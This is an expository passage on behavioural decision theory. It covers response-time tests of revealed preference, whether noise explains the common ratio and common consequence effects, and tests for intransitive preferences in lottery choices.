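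The model can also be applied when people learn, as in an experiment reported in *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making* (Deng, Kellen and Hotaling, 2026). Fifty people moved through decision trees. In each tree they went left or right, a random draw moved them on, and then they made a second choice and faced another draw. Going left was better for anyone who planned to make the better second choice. Going right looked better to anyone who treated all the final prizes on each side as equally likely. Someone who went right may therefore have planned but chosen right by mistake, or may not have planned.

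People faced each tree four times, with its branches reshuffled, and the analysis allowed both preferences and error rates to change halfway through. The researchers estimated that 30% of people were planning in the first half and 49% in the second, while the error rate fell from 22% to 15%. These estimates imply that about 39% of first-half moves went left, the move that planning favors, so the raw choices would have overstated how common planning was.

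The exact shares are less certain. Deng and colleagues also fitted a model of how people mentally simulate each tree, which classified half the participants as planning from the start and only 24% as beginning to plan later. That model also covered simpler trees, for which the true-and-error estimates of planning were higher, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

Linked answers can also depend on each other because people want to seem consistent. Fisher and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people planned whether they would take a gamble again after winning or losing, then decided once they knew the result. Because the decision came straight after the plan, some people may have just repeated their answer, so the researchers added a probability of repetition to the model. They were testing a rule of thumb which predicts that, for most of the gambles, everyone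 truly prefers to decline both times. If that were right, four refusals should be at least as common as four acceptances, whatever the error rates and however often people repeated themselves. The data violated this condition.

### Why fast choices matter

In the true-and-error model, people err less than half the time, so someone who picks x in most repeats of a question within a block probably prefers x. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that this inference can fail with other kinds of noise. In their example, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a one-in-20 chance of $20. Her tastes vary as in Bhatia and Loomes's first example, with a utility of z^α and α between 0.4 and 1.4. There is no response noise, and she picks the sure dollar 60% of the time. The gamble's utility is up to 2.31 higher than the dollar's when she feels bold, and at most 0.83 lower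 when she feels cautious. On average it is 0.05 higher. If her core preference is the average, she prefers the gamble even though she usually picks the dollar.

If noise can have any distribution with a mean of zero, choice frequencies give no information about which option a person prefers. Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors use response times to overcome this problem.

Close decisions tend to be slow. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, and longer to choose between colours or lotteries they like about equally. A common explanation is that the brain gathers noisy evidence until one option is clearly ahead, which takes longer when the options are nearly equal.

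Suppose that each time a person compares x and y, she experiences a utility difference v. She picks x if v is positive and y if it is negative, and she decides faster when the difference is larger in either direction. Her core preference is the average of v. She might pick x often by small margins and y occasionally by large ones, so that she prefers y on average, but then her choices of y should be fast. The response-time test checks for this. Let G(x,t) be the probability that she picks x and takes no longer than t to do so, which is p(x,y) multiplied by the share of her x choices made within that time. Define G(y,t) in the same way for y. The test infers a preference for x if

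G(x,t) ≥ G(y,t)

at every time limit t. So she must pick x within any time limit at least as often as she picks y.

The proof is short. Choosing within time t means that the utility difference is at least some size w, so the condition says that P(v ≥ w) is at least as large as P(v ≤ −w) for every w. The average of v is

∫₀^∞ [P(v ≥ w) − P(v ≤ −w)] dw,

and the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average can't favour y. If the inequality is strict at some time limit, she strictly prefers x. The researcher doesn't need to know how large a difference goes with a two-second choice, only that larger differences produce faster choices.

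### A majority that passes and one that fails

Suppose two people each choose 20 times between $50 for certain and an 80% chance of $70. The table shows how many times each person had chosen each option by each time limit. For simplicity, the example treats these counts as exact probabilities and uses only four time limits.

| Time limit | First person: $50 | First person: gamble | Second person: $50 | Second person: gamble |
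|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 seconds | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 seconds | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 8 seconds | 12 | 8 | 14 | 6 |

The first person takes the $50 only 60% of the time, but she chooses it more often than the gamble within every time limit, so she passes the test and prefers the $50. Between four and six seconds, she picks the gamble three times and the $50 twice. This doesn't change the result, because her faster choices favour the $50 and reflect larger differences in how much she values the two options.

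The second person takes the $50 in 70% of her choices but fails the test, because four of her five fastest choices are gambles. Suppose that choices in the four time bands, from fastest to slowest, reflect utility differences of 10, 3, 2 and 1. Her average difference in favor of the $50 is then −0.45, so she prefers the gamble. If the fastest choices reflect a difference of 4 instead of 10, the average is +0.45 and she prefers the $50. Her choices and response times are consistent with both sets of utility differences, so the researcher can't infer either preference.

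Response times can also help with cycles. Suppose the adviser, whose daily rankings combine into a cycle, gets a utility of 3 from her top-ranked meeting place each day, 2 from the next and 1 from the last. On two days out of three, she picks the alumni centre over the library by a margin of 1, and on the third she picks the library by a margin of 2. The larger margin makes her library choices faster, so the alumni centre fails the test.

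Whenever each difference comes from subtracting one option's momentary utility from another's, the average differences around a cycle add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Under this test, someone who shifts between coherent preferences therefore can't show a strict preference at every step of a cycle, but someone with a stable cyclic preference can. The original theorem assumes a single utility function, which rules out intransitive preferences, but its proof uses only one pair at a time, so researchers can apply the test to each pair in a possible cycle.

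### What the test assumes

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that their test reveals preferences without any assumptions about the structure of noise. Their theorem supports this for the noise's shape, which can be lopsided and can differ from pair to pair. But the theorem does require the noise to average zero, the distribution of utility differences to have no gaps, and response times to fall as the utility difference grows.

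The requirement that noise averages zero is partly a definition of preference. If someone consistently misreads a gamble as better than it is, the test will count the misreading as part of her preference. The average also depends on the scale of utility. In the example with the sure dollar, the formula gives $1 a utility of 1 whatever α is. If we rescale the chooser's utility so that $20 always has a utility of 1, she makes the same choices, but now the sure dollar is worth about 0.05 more than the gamble on average. Response times could show which scale governs her decisions, since her fastest choices would be gambles on the first scale and sure dollars on the second. The test therefore measures preference in whatever units determine how fast she decides. Comparing pairs in a cycle also requires these units to be the same for every pair.

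The timing assumption can hold despite some carelessness. If a person sometimes stops paying attention and clicks at random, those clicks add equally to both sides of the inequality at every time limit. But a habit of quickly clicking the sure amount adds to one side only, and could look like a strong preference. Practice may also be a problem. Adamo and Coricelli's students got faster over the spaced repeats, and if someone speeds up while her tastes shift towards y, her choices of y will be fast only because they came late. Announced repeats are even less suitable, since people may have planned all their answers at the first screen.

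Small samples are a more practical problem. Suppose someone picks x 12 times and y eight times, and her response times are unrelated to her choices. Her true probabilities easily satisfy the condition. But in about 62% of such samples, y answers will outnumber x answers within some time limit, often because one of her fastest answers happened to be y. Someone who is exactly indifferent would appear to satisfy the condition in one direction or the other in about a third of samples of 20 answers. A researcher therefore has to allow for sampling error in the whole distribution of response times, and there may be only a few response times for the less popular option.

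The condition is sufficient for a preference but not necessary, so we can't infer what a person prefers when it fails. We may still learn something about the noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the test always recovers the right preference if the noise is symmetric and the timing assumption holds. It also does so in standard models of evidence gathering. If neither option passes, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, at least one of the two assumptions about symmetry and timing must be wrong.

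Researchers who assume symmetric noise can use response times to predict choices that a person hasn't yet made. If she picks a over c and b over c, but picks a much faster, she probably prefers a to b. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani measure this speed as the time by which she has picked the option on half of all occasions, where the total includes occasions on which she picked the alternative. Under symmetric noise, this time corresponds to her average utility difference between the option and the alternative.

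They tried the method on two sets of repeated choices between lotteries and predicted 76% and 72% of new choices correctly. Standard methods, which assume particular formulas for utility and noise, predicted at most 60% and 59% correctly. These results support the idea that response times carry information about strength of preference, but they aren't a test of the version that allows lopsided noise. When the researchers also assumed Fechnerian noise to predict exact choice frequencies, the method no longer did better than standard methods.

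## Is the common ratio effect a preference or a product of noise?

In the best-known demonstration of the common ratio effect, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of people chose $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000. When the experimenters divided both chances by four, 65% chose the 20% chance of $4,000 over the 25% chance of $3,000. This switch violates independence if it reflects what people prefer. But people's answers contain some noise, which can change these percentages substantially.

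### How noise can produce the effect

Suppose someone obeys expected utility theory and values a sure prize at 1 and a gamble at 0.9. With logit noise of scale 0.1, she takes the sure prize 73% of the time. Dividing both chances of winning by four shrinks the gap in value from 0.1 to 0.025, so she takes the safer option only 56% of the time. The table adds a person who values the gamble at 1.1, with errors on the two questions assumed to be independent.

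| | Gamble worth 0.9 | Gamble worth 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the safer option in the original question | 73% | 27% |
| Takes the safer option after scaling | 56% | 44% |
| Safe, then risky (the common ratio effect) | 32% | 15% |
| Risky, then safe (the reverse) | 15% | 32% |

The first person shows the common ratio effect about twice as often as its reverse, although her core preference is consistent with expected utility theory. The second person shows the reverse more often. This kind of noise therefore produces an apparent effect only when most people prefer the sure prize, and experimenters have usually chosen prizes for which most people do.

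A random preference model over expected utilities predicts no such gap. If the first person's choices came from shifting tastes, she would take the safer option 73% of the time on each question, and each mixed pattern would appear 20% of the time.

### What 143 experiments found

Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, collected data from 39 articles, covering 143 experimental designs and 14,909 pairs of answers. For each design, they compared how many people showed the classic pattern with how many showed the reverse. The common ratio effect appeared in 59.4% of the designs, the reverse effect in 10.5%, and neither in 30.1%.

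Echenique and Tserenjigmid cite a figure of 78% for the same survey, which is the share of designs (112 of 143) in which the classic pattern outnumbered the reverse. The difference was statistically significant in only 85 designs, or 59%. Neither figure is corrected for the bias in the table above.

Some of the reverse results look like noise too. Nine of the 15 come from Blavatskyy's own earlier experiments. In one of those, only 9% of people took $15 for certain over a 75% chance of $40, and 37% took the safer option after both chances were divided by three. Scaling moved the shares towards an even split, as in the right-hand column of the table. But when the sure prize was $30, 72% took it and 87% took the safer option after scaling. Noise that grows relative to the gap in value can't explain that increase, because it moves majorities towards 50%.

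The choice of lotteries strongly affected the results. Lowering the common ratio by 0.1 (for instance, multiplying the chances by 0.2 instead of 0.3) made the classic pattern about five percentage points more common. This fits the noise account, because a smaller ratio shrinks the gap in value further. It also fits most theories in which people really prefer certainty, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

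How the lotteries were displayed also mattered. In an experiment by Leland and co-authors in the survey, 54 of 137 people showed the classic pattern with an ordinary display of the probabilities, and 11 of 137 did so when they saw the same lotteries in a frequency format. The frequency format may have made people's choices less noisy, or it may have made people less inclined to treat 20% and 25% as nearly the same. Either way, the effect depends on the display format, which expected utility theory treats as irrelevant.

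### The case that noise is enough

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that this record reveals little about what people prefer. They distinguish the common ratio effect, a pattern in choices, from a common ratio preference, the systematic violation that the pattern is supposed to reveal.

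In an appendix to an earlier draft, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) calculated how much of the common ratio effect could come from noise if everyone obeyed expected utility theory. They let people differ in both preferences and noise, and assumed only that each person picks their preferred option at least half the time. For example, two-thirds of a group might prefer the safer option, always choosing it when it is certain but choosing at random once both options' probabilities are scaled down, while the other third always take the gamble. The share choosing the safer option would then fall from two-thirds to one-third, even though everyone's preferences fit the theory.

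Under these assumptions, the share choosing the safer option can fall by up to 50 percentage points. But a fall that large requires an odd group, in which people who prefer the safer option make mistakes only after the probabilities are scaled down, and people who prefer the gamble make mistakes only before. If everyone is at least as noisy after scaling as before, the share can fall to no less than half its original value. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment it fell from 80% to 35%, slightly below the 40% limit, and sampling error could explain the difference.

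The average fall in the share choosing the safer option across the 143 designs was much smaller, from 67% to 48%, and noise could easily produce it. But in about a dozen designs, all with a common ratio of 0.25 or less, the share fell by more than 50 points. Although several of these experiments were very small, one, by Birnbaum, had 740 participants. In that study, 90% preferred $50 for certain to an even chance of $100, and only 35% preferred a 2% chance of $50 to a 1% chance of $100. Under the most permissive version of the noise account, the second figure would have stayed above 40%. Only three participants were paid, so the choices were close to hypothetical, but the result is still hard to dismiss as unbiased noise.

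### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan and colleagues addressed this problem by asking people for valuations. In one question, a participant might name the sure amount she values exactly as much as an 80% chance of $70. In the linked question, she names an amount such that a 25% chance of winning it is as good as a 20% chance of $70. Under expected utility theory, the two amounts should be the same. Someone who especially likes certainty would accept less in the first question, so a common ratio preference shows up as a higher amount in the second.

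Asking people to state an amount has an advantage over asking them to choose, because errors in stated amounts can cancel out. If someone's answers are $5 too high as often as they are $5 too low, her average answer is correct, and the same is true of larger errors that balance in this way. A choice records only which option she picked, so larger errors move the share of choices towards 50%.

In an online experiment with 900 people, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common ratio preference in participants' valuations, though participants differed a good deal. The same people also made paired choices, which the researchers used to show how noise can produce the common ratio effect even in people without the preference. Participants' valuations also helped predict their patterns of choice, so the valuations seem to have measured something real.

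### Are valuations any safer?

Average stated amounts are reliable only if the noise adds to the amounts themselves. If it adds to utility, as in the Fechnerian models, it can bias the averages. Suppose a participant's utility for z dollars is the square root of z, and noise raises or lowers the expected utility of an option by 0.5 with equal probability. After the probabilities are scaled down, the true expected utilities are a quarter as large but the noise is the same size, so offsetting a given error takes a much larger change in dollars. The table shows her average answers to two kinds of question. In one, she names the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of $70. In the other, she names the prize for which an 80% chance of winning is as good as a sure $50.

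| She names | Noise-free answer | Average answer, original question | Average answer after scaling | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sure amount | $44.80 | $45.05 | $48.80 | Common ratio preference |
| The gamble's prize | $78.10 | $78.50 | $84.40 | The reverse |

Noise raises both the average sure amount and the average gamble prize that people name when their utility curves flatten out, because an upward error is then worth more dollars than an equal downward error. Both averages rose in an older experiment by Castillo and Eil, which McGranaghan and colleagues describe in their appendix. After the chances were divided by four, the average rose from $3.95 to $4.41 when people named the sure amount, and from $9.77 to $10.22 when they named the gamble's prize. These answers contradict each other if read as preferences, but make more sense if dividing the chances made people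 noisier.

This bias doesn't obviously explain why the 2024 experiment found no common ratio preference. It would have made risk-averse people who name sure amounts appear to have one. The experiment used both kinds of question, so the biases would have worked against each other in any pooled result.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that expected utility theory with utility noise is compatible with any pair of average valuations, if the researcher can choose the shape of the utility function and the size of the noise. The theorem is correct, but the extreme cases require people to give very strange answers. Someone with square-root utility would normally value an 80% chance of $30 at about $19. Noise could push her average up to $38 only if half of her answers were close to zero and the other half close to $77, more than twice the most she could win.

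A safer method is to count how often the amount is higher after scaling, ignoring the size of the difference. If expected utility theory holds and the noise is symmetric, this should happen half the time. The person in the table passes this test, although her averages are biased. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that the count can also mislead if the errors on the two questions are correlated asymmetrically, and they construct examples in which each error is symmetric on its own.

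There is little evidence on whether valuation noise is symmetric. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, give two reasons to doubt that it is. First, valuations often disagree with choices, as in preference reversals. Second, the response-time test should always reveal a preference if the noise is symmetric, but it failed for 10.5% of pairs in their own data and for between 23% and 43% in three other datasets. Both reasons are indirect. The test failures concern noise in choices rather than valuations, and some of them must be due to small samples.

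It seems clear that people don't use one stable ranking in every task. In *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, Schneider and Shor (2016) used the same common ratio lotteries in three tasks and found systematic differences between people's choices, prices and ratings of how happy they would be. A null result in valuations is therefore weaker evidence about choices than it would be if the two tasks had the same sources of error.

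### Counting majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid would rather keep the choices and change the criterion. The usual criterion, which they call the weak paired-choice test, treats any fall in the share choosing the safer option as evidence for the common ratio effect. Their strong paired-choice test requires the majority to switch: more than half must choose the safer option when it is certain, and no more than half may choose it after scaling. (They also count the case in which exactly half choose it at first and fewer than half do so afterwards.)

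For a single person, the strong test avoids the problem in the first table. When the gap in value shrinks, Fechnerian noise pulls her choice probability towards one half but never past it. The test also works under random expected utility and under several models with correlated errors. Kahneman and Tversky's original result passes the strong test.

By this standard, 41% of the 143 designs show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. These counts use the observed shares as they are, so a fall from 51% to 49% in the share choosing the safer option would count as the effect. But they leave out any design in which most people still chose the safer option after scaling, even if many had switched.

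The strong test can give a false positive because the 143 designs record groups of people, usually with one answer per person to each question, and a majority of a group needn't behave like a majority of one person's answers. Suppose that everyone values the sure prize at 1, that 60% of people value the gamble at 0.94 and that the other 40% value it at 1.12. With logit noise of scale 0.02 for everyone, 57% of the group take the sure prize, but only 48% take the safer option after the chances are divided by four. The strong test would indicate a common ratio effect, although nobody in the group has that preference. The shift occurs because the majority's preference is weaker than the minority's, so noise reverses more of the majority's choices after scaling.

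Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that group data are useful only if people share some preferences. But they argue that the alternative is worse, because a researcher who allows for every possible mixture of people and noise will almost never detect a violation. They simulated someone whose preferences follow prospect theory and clearly violate independence. In 10,000 simulated experiments with 100 choices per question, the strong test detected the violation 9,727 times. In only three experiments did the choice shares fall outside the range allowed by McGranaghan and colleagues' noise account.

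The wide range seems to be a poor way to find violations, but the strong test also seems unsafe for groups. The example with the 60% majority produced a fall of only nine points, and bigger falls across 50% require noisier people or more unusual mixtures. A fall from 80% to 35% is much better evidence than one from 55% to 46%, but designs with either result count equally in the 41% figure.

### Where experimenters look

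Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the strong test to the choices in McGranaghan and colleagues' 2024 experiment and found the common ratio effect in 10% of cases and the reverse in another 10%. The two sides therefore agree that there is no general tendency in those data, but they disagree about why the older experiments had such different results.

Whether an experiment finds the common ratio effect depends partly on its prizes and probabilities. Older experiments mostly used a sure prize worth between 75% and 100% of the gamble's average payout, while McGranaghan and colleagues deliberately used a wider range. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated the choices of a person with prospect theory preferences across 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The effect appeared in only 383 of them (10.5%), and in all 383 the sure prize was within 20% of the gamble's average payout. In the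 other combinations, one option was so much better that scaling down the probabilities didn't change the choice.

We should therefore expect a low rate of the effect in widely spread choice problems even if everyone has the preference. But the simulated person never showed the reverse effect, so her preferences can't account for the 10% of cases in which it appeared. This defence doesn't explain the valuations either. A valuation finds a person's point of indifference wherever it lies, so it should detect a common ratio preference without the experimenter having to guess the right prizes.

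### Eleven answers from each person

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoid the problem with groups by asking each person the same questions many times. In their study, 115 students in Zurich answered 18 questions 11 times each. Three sets of questions tested the common ratio effect. In one, for example, students chose between 16 francs for certain and an 80% chance of 21 francs, and also between a 25% chance of 16 francs and a 20% chance of 21. Across the pairs used to test the common ratio and common consequence effects, students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases.

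The simplest analysis classifies each student by the option she chose in most of her 11 answers. On average, 16% mostly took the gamble when the alternative was certain, and 58% did so after scaling. Noise still affects this measure. If every student were like the first person in this section, for whom the gamble is worth 0.9, about 5% would mostly take the gamble before scaling and 34% would do so after.

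The researchers therefore used the response-time test, which shows a preference for an option only if the person picks it at least as often as the alternative within every time limit. The test revealed a preference in 89% of cases. The table covers students with a revealed preference on both questions in a set.

| Set | Students | Prefer the gamble to the sure prize | Prefer the riskier option after scaling |
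|---|---|---|---|
| I | 94 | 9% | 61% |
| II | 95 | 12% | 65% |
| III | 97 | 14% | 52% |

In Set I, the number of students who preferred the riskier option rose from eight to 57, so at least 49 of the 94 students must have preferred the sure prize and then the riskier option. That is at least 43% of all 115 students, even if everyone whose preferences the test couldn't determine obeys expected utility theory.

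Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that noise can't explain these preferences, whatever its shape. This is a little too strong, because 11 answers are not many. Someone who tossed a coin every time, at speeds unrelated to her answers, would pass the test in one direction or the other about 45% of the time. But for noise to bring choices of the riskier option anywhere near 60% after scaling, it would have to turn almost everyone into a coin-tosser. The test should then have failed much more often, but it revealed a preference in 86% of the scaled-down pairs. The researchers smoothed the response times first, which may have raised this rate somewhat, but probably not from 45% to 86%.

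The test counts consistent misperceptions as preferences, so some of these students may simply see 20% and 25% as practically the same and choose the bigger prize. The large effect of the frequency format suggests that some people wouldn't endorse that choice after thinking about it.

The experiment gives strong evidence that many people have a common ratio preference for lotteries like these, but it doesn't show that the preference is universal or that it extends to very different lotteries. The example with 16 and 21 francs uses the same probabilities as Kahneman and Tversky's original.

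### The common consequence effect

The common consequence effect, Allais's other challenge to independence, is a useful comparison because it involves no scaling. One of the Zurich examples offers a choice between 17 francs for certain and a gamble with a 15% chance of 23 francs, an 80% chance of 17 and a 5% chance of nothing. The linked question replaces an 80% chance of 17 francs in both options with an 80% chance of nothing, which leaves a 20% chance of 17 against a 15% chance of 23. People show the effect if they choose the sure 17 francs in the first question and the 15% chance of 23 in the second.

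Under expected utility theory, the gap in value is the same in both questions:

u(17) − 0.15 × u(23) − 0.8 × u(17) = 0.2 × u(17) − 0.15 × u(23).

Fechnerian noise of constant size therefore leaves the choice probability the same in both questions, so the main explanation for a spurious common ratio effect doesn't apply. Noise could still create a difference if one question is harder than the other, which is quite possible when only one of them includes a gamble with three outcomes.

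The evidence for the common consequence effect is weaker. In an earlier survey of 81 designs, Blavatskyy and his co-authors found the standard effect in 47%, the reverse in 20% and neither in 33%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found it in two of their three sets, where the share preferring the riskier option rose from 37% to 52% and from 34% to 53% when the sure prize was removed. In the third, the share was 33% with the sure prize and 31% without it.

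*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much research on both effects depends on a few famous examples. A third of the common ratio designs use Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, and 42% of the common consequence designs use Allais's. In the common ratio experiments, the classic pattern is 30 percentage points more frequent than the reverse with the famous probabilities and 19 points more frequent with others. In the common consequence experiments, it is 17 points more frequent with the famous probabilities but three points less frequent with others.

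### One experiment on both effects

The 2026 paper also reports a new experiment that links the two effects. Its 2,102 online participants faced problems built from five options like these:

| Option | Chance of $27 | Chance of $35 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | none |
| B | none | 90% |
| Mixture of A and B | 90% | 9% |
| C | 10% | none |
| D | none | 9% |

The test for the common ratio effect compares A with B, and C with D. The test for the common consequence effect keeps the second comparison but replaces B in the first with a mixture that gives A with 90% probability and B with 10%. Someone who ranks this mixture above both A and B likes to mix.

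Participants named the top prize that would make the two options in each comparison equally good. A lower prize means that the person needs less persuasion to take the risk. Write h(AB), h(AM) and h(CD) for the prizes she names in the comparisons with B, with the mixture and between C and D. Then

h(AB) − h(CD) = [h(AB) − h(AM)] + [h(AM) − h(CD)].

A person's common ratio preference equals their liking for mixtures plus their common consequence preference, so the three can't vary independently.

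Across 20 combinations of probabilities, McGranaghan and colleagues found that the average common ratio preference was modest over much of the range. It grew as the common ratio fell and disappeared at the two largest ratios. The common consequence preference was small when B had a high chance of winning and became a substantial reverse preference when that chance was low. People liked mixtures in almost all combinations. The researchers also used a pilot to pick prizes for which the biases from noise would roughly balance, and paired choices with those prizes led to the same conclusions.

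This is a change from 2024, when many of the same researchers found no systematic common ratio preference. A preference that depends so heavily on the ratio would be easy to miss in an average over many problems, although the two experiments also differ in other ways. The new result is also hard to attribute to utility noise. Participants named the gamble's prize, and with that method utility noise makes risk-averse people appear to have a reverse preference, which gets stronger as the ratio falls. The researchers found the opposite. Other kinds of noise might have a different effect, for instance if unsure participants tended to choose prizes near the middle of the list.

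The averages hide large differences between people. Each participant could show the standard preference, its reverse or neither on each of the three comparisons, giving 27 possible combinations. The most common was a common ratio preference, a reverse common consequence preference and a preference for mixtures, but it made up only 15% of the observations. The researchers used repeated measures of the same valuations to estimate that about half of the variation reflects stable differences in preference and the rest is noise.

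None of the leading alternatives to expected utility theory predicts that most common combination. Most were built to produce both of Allais's effects at once, and many imply that people are indifferent to such mixtures or dislike them. Even the theory by Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors, in which having several utility functions can make a coin flip attractive, implies that people are indifferent to mixing a sure amount with a gamble of this kind. McGranaghan and colleagues suggest instead that people weigh their total chance of winning something against how good the winnings would be. They designed this model to fit their own data, so it still needs to be tested on new lotteries.

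## Do people have intransitive preferences or only noisy ones?

Someone who shows the common ratio effect can still rank all lotteries consistently. Rank-dependent utility, for example, allows the effect but gives each lottery a single value, so anyone who follows it has transitive preferences. A stable cycle would be more serious, because it would contradict every theory in which people value each option separately and pick the one with the higher value.

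### Tversky's gambles

Tversky looked for such cycles in 1969 with five gambles that each paid one prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, with no number. Tversky expected some of them to overlook the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles, such as A and B, and take the bigger prize. The difference between A and E would be too large to overlook, so they would take E. These choices would form a cycle: A over B, B over C, C over D, D over E, and E over A.

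Tversky tried the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept eight who had shown signs of the pattern. They answered each of the ten possible questions 20 times over five sessions, with other questions in between. Almost all of them produced at least one cycle in their majority choices. Because he had selected these students, his experiment can't show how common cycles are. But the selection couldn't have created cycles in the answers they gave afterwards, so even one convincing case would show that intransitive preferences exist.

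A majority of 20 answers can arise by chance. Someone who slightly prefers A to B, and picks A 55% of the time, will still pick B in most of her 20 answers about a quarter of the time. With ten pairs, a few such accidents can easily produce a cycle. A fair test must check whether any of the 120 possible rankings of five gambles could have produced a person's answers. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, point out that Tversky's analysis did not allow for participants having different true rankings.

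Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight students, according to the literature review in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024). That doesn't show that the other seven had transitive preferences, because 20 answers per pair are too few to reliably detect a weak cycle. Someone with a 60% chance of picking one gamble over another has only about a 13% chance of picking it 15 or more times out of 20, which is the number needed to rule out a coin toss.

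### Testing for shifting rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues objected to the criterion because their adviser who chooses by distance fails it even though the adviser's rankings are coherent. They therefore tested the triangle inequality, which any mixture of rankings satisfies. With five or fewer options, the converse also holds, so choice probabilities that satisfy the inequality for every three options could have come from some mixture of rankings.

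"Transitivity of Preferences" (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) repeats Tversky's experiment with 18 new people and larger prizes, and reexamines his data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. The triangle inequality often held even where weak stochastic transitivity failed, and the paper concludes that nobody had yet produced unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences.

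Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, pooled Tversky's eight participants with the 18 new ones. If we take the observed choice frequencies at face value, 12 of the 26 people satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, four satisfy only the triangle inequality, and ten satisfy neither. The four who satisfy only the triangle inequality have majority choices that form a cycle.

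More people satisfy the triangle inequality than weak stochastic transitivity, even though the triangle inequality is harder to satisfy by chance with five options. If all ten choice probabilities were drawn at random, they would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity about 12% of the time and the triangle inequality less than 5% of the time. The counts ignore sampling error, so some of the ten people who failed both tests may have failed by chance, especially if their true probabilities were close to the limit.

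Passing the triangle inequality doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. The academic with the $500 rule would pass if she made enough mistakes. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that people who have no ranking at all, and choose by a procedure with a random element, will usually give transitive answers when there are three options. A small number of cycles is therefore weak evidence that people have transitive preferences and make occasional mistakes.

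The tests also assume that a person draws a new ranking for every choice. Birnbaum (2011) criticised this assumption in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, as part of the dispute over whether repeated answers are independent.

### How intransitive is each person?

A pass-or-fail test of transitivity treats mild and severe violations alike. Ok and Tserenjigmid instead score each person from 0 to 1. They choose a threshold, say 40%, and count a person as strictly preferring x to y if she picks y less than 40% as often as x. They then check whether these strict preferences are transitive, and repeat the check for every threshold from 0 to 100%. Her score is the share of thresholds at which her strict preferences are transitive.

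The table works out the scores for four familiar choosers.

| Chooser | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic with a fixed ranking and slips | Passes | Passes | 1.00 |
| Adviser with majorities of 90%, 90% and 70% | Passes | Fails | 0.68 |
| Adviser who chooses by distance | Fails | Passes | 0.50 |
| Academic with the $500 rule and slips | Fails | Fails | 0.11 |

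The adviser who chooses by distance picks the less popular place half as often as the more popular one in every pair. At thresholds up to 50%, both places count as acceptable, so she has no strict preferences and passes. Above 50%, her strict preferences form a cycle.

Of the 26 real participants, nine scored 1 and two scored 0.93. Ok and Tserenjigmid think those two might also count as fully rational after allowing for sampling error. Five people scored far below the rest, three of them under 0.2. Two of those three were Tversky's own participants, including the lowest scorer, at 0.05. Tversky had concluded that the lowest scorer and one other participant violated weak stochastic transitivity. But the other participant's choices satisfy the triangle inequality, so shifting rankings could explain them.

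The scale is designed to give lower scores to people who shift between opposed rankings. Ok and Tserenjigmid give the example of a politician who tosses a coin before each statement to decide whether to speak as a committed Republican or as a socialist. Few people would call this politician rational, although each statement follows from a coherent set of views. This view of rationality is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from a low score whether someone has intransitive preferences or merely changeable ones.

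Researchers can also run mixture tests on whole populations. Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, tested whether the spending of British households fits any mixture of transitive preferences, and found that it doesn't. The data did fit a model with a weaker rule, under which a household that buys one basket of goods when it could afford another never buys the second when it could afford the first. This rule still allows preferences to cycle among three or more baskets.

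A model with a weaker rule will always fit at least as well as one with a stricter rule, so its success is not surprising. The rejection of transitive preferences is more interesting, but the test assumes that the mix of tastes in the population stays the same while prices change, and that people make no mistakes. Changing tastes or errors could therefore explain some of the transitive model's failure.

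### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Economists have also tried to provoke cycles by building lotteries around a particular theory of how they arise. Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, assumes that people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option. Suppose an urn contains equal numbers of red, white and blue balls, and the colour drawn decides what each lottery pays:

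| Lottery | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| Y | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Z | $10 | $30 | $20 |

Suppose someone minds missing out on $20 more than twice as much as missing out on $10. Lottery X pays $10 more than Y on red and on white but $20 less on blue, so she prefers Y. By the same reasoning she prefers Z to Y and X to Z, so her preferences form a cycle. All three lotteries offer the same prizes with the same chances, so any theory that values each lottery only by its own prizes and chances predicts that she is indifferent.

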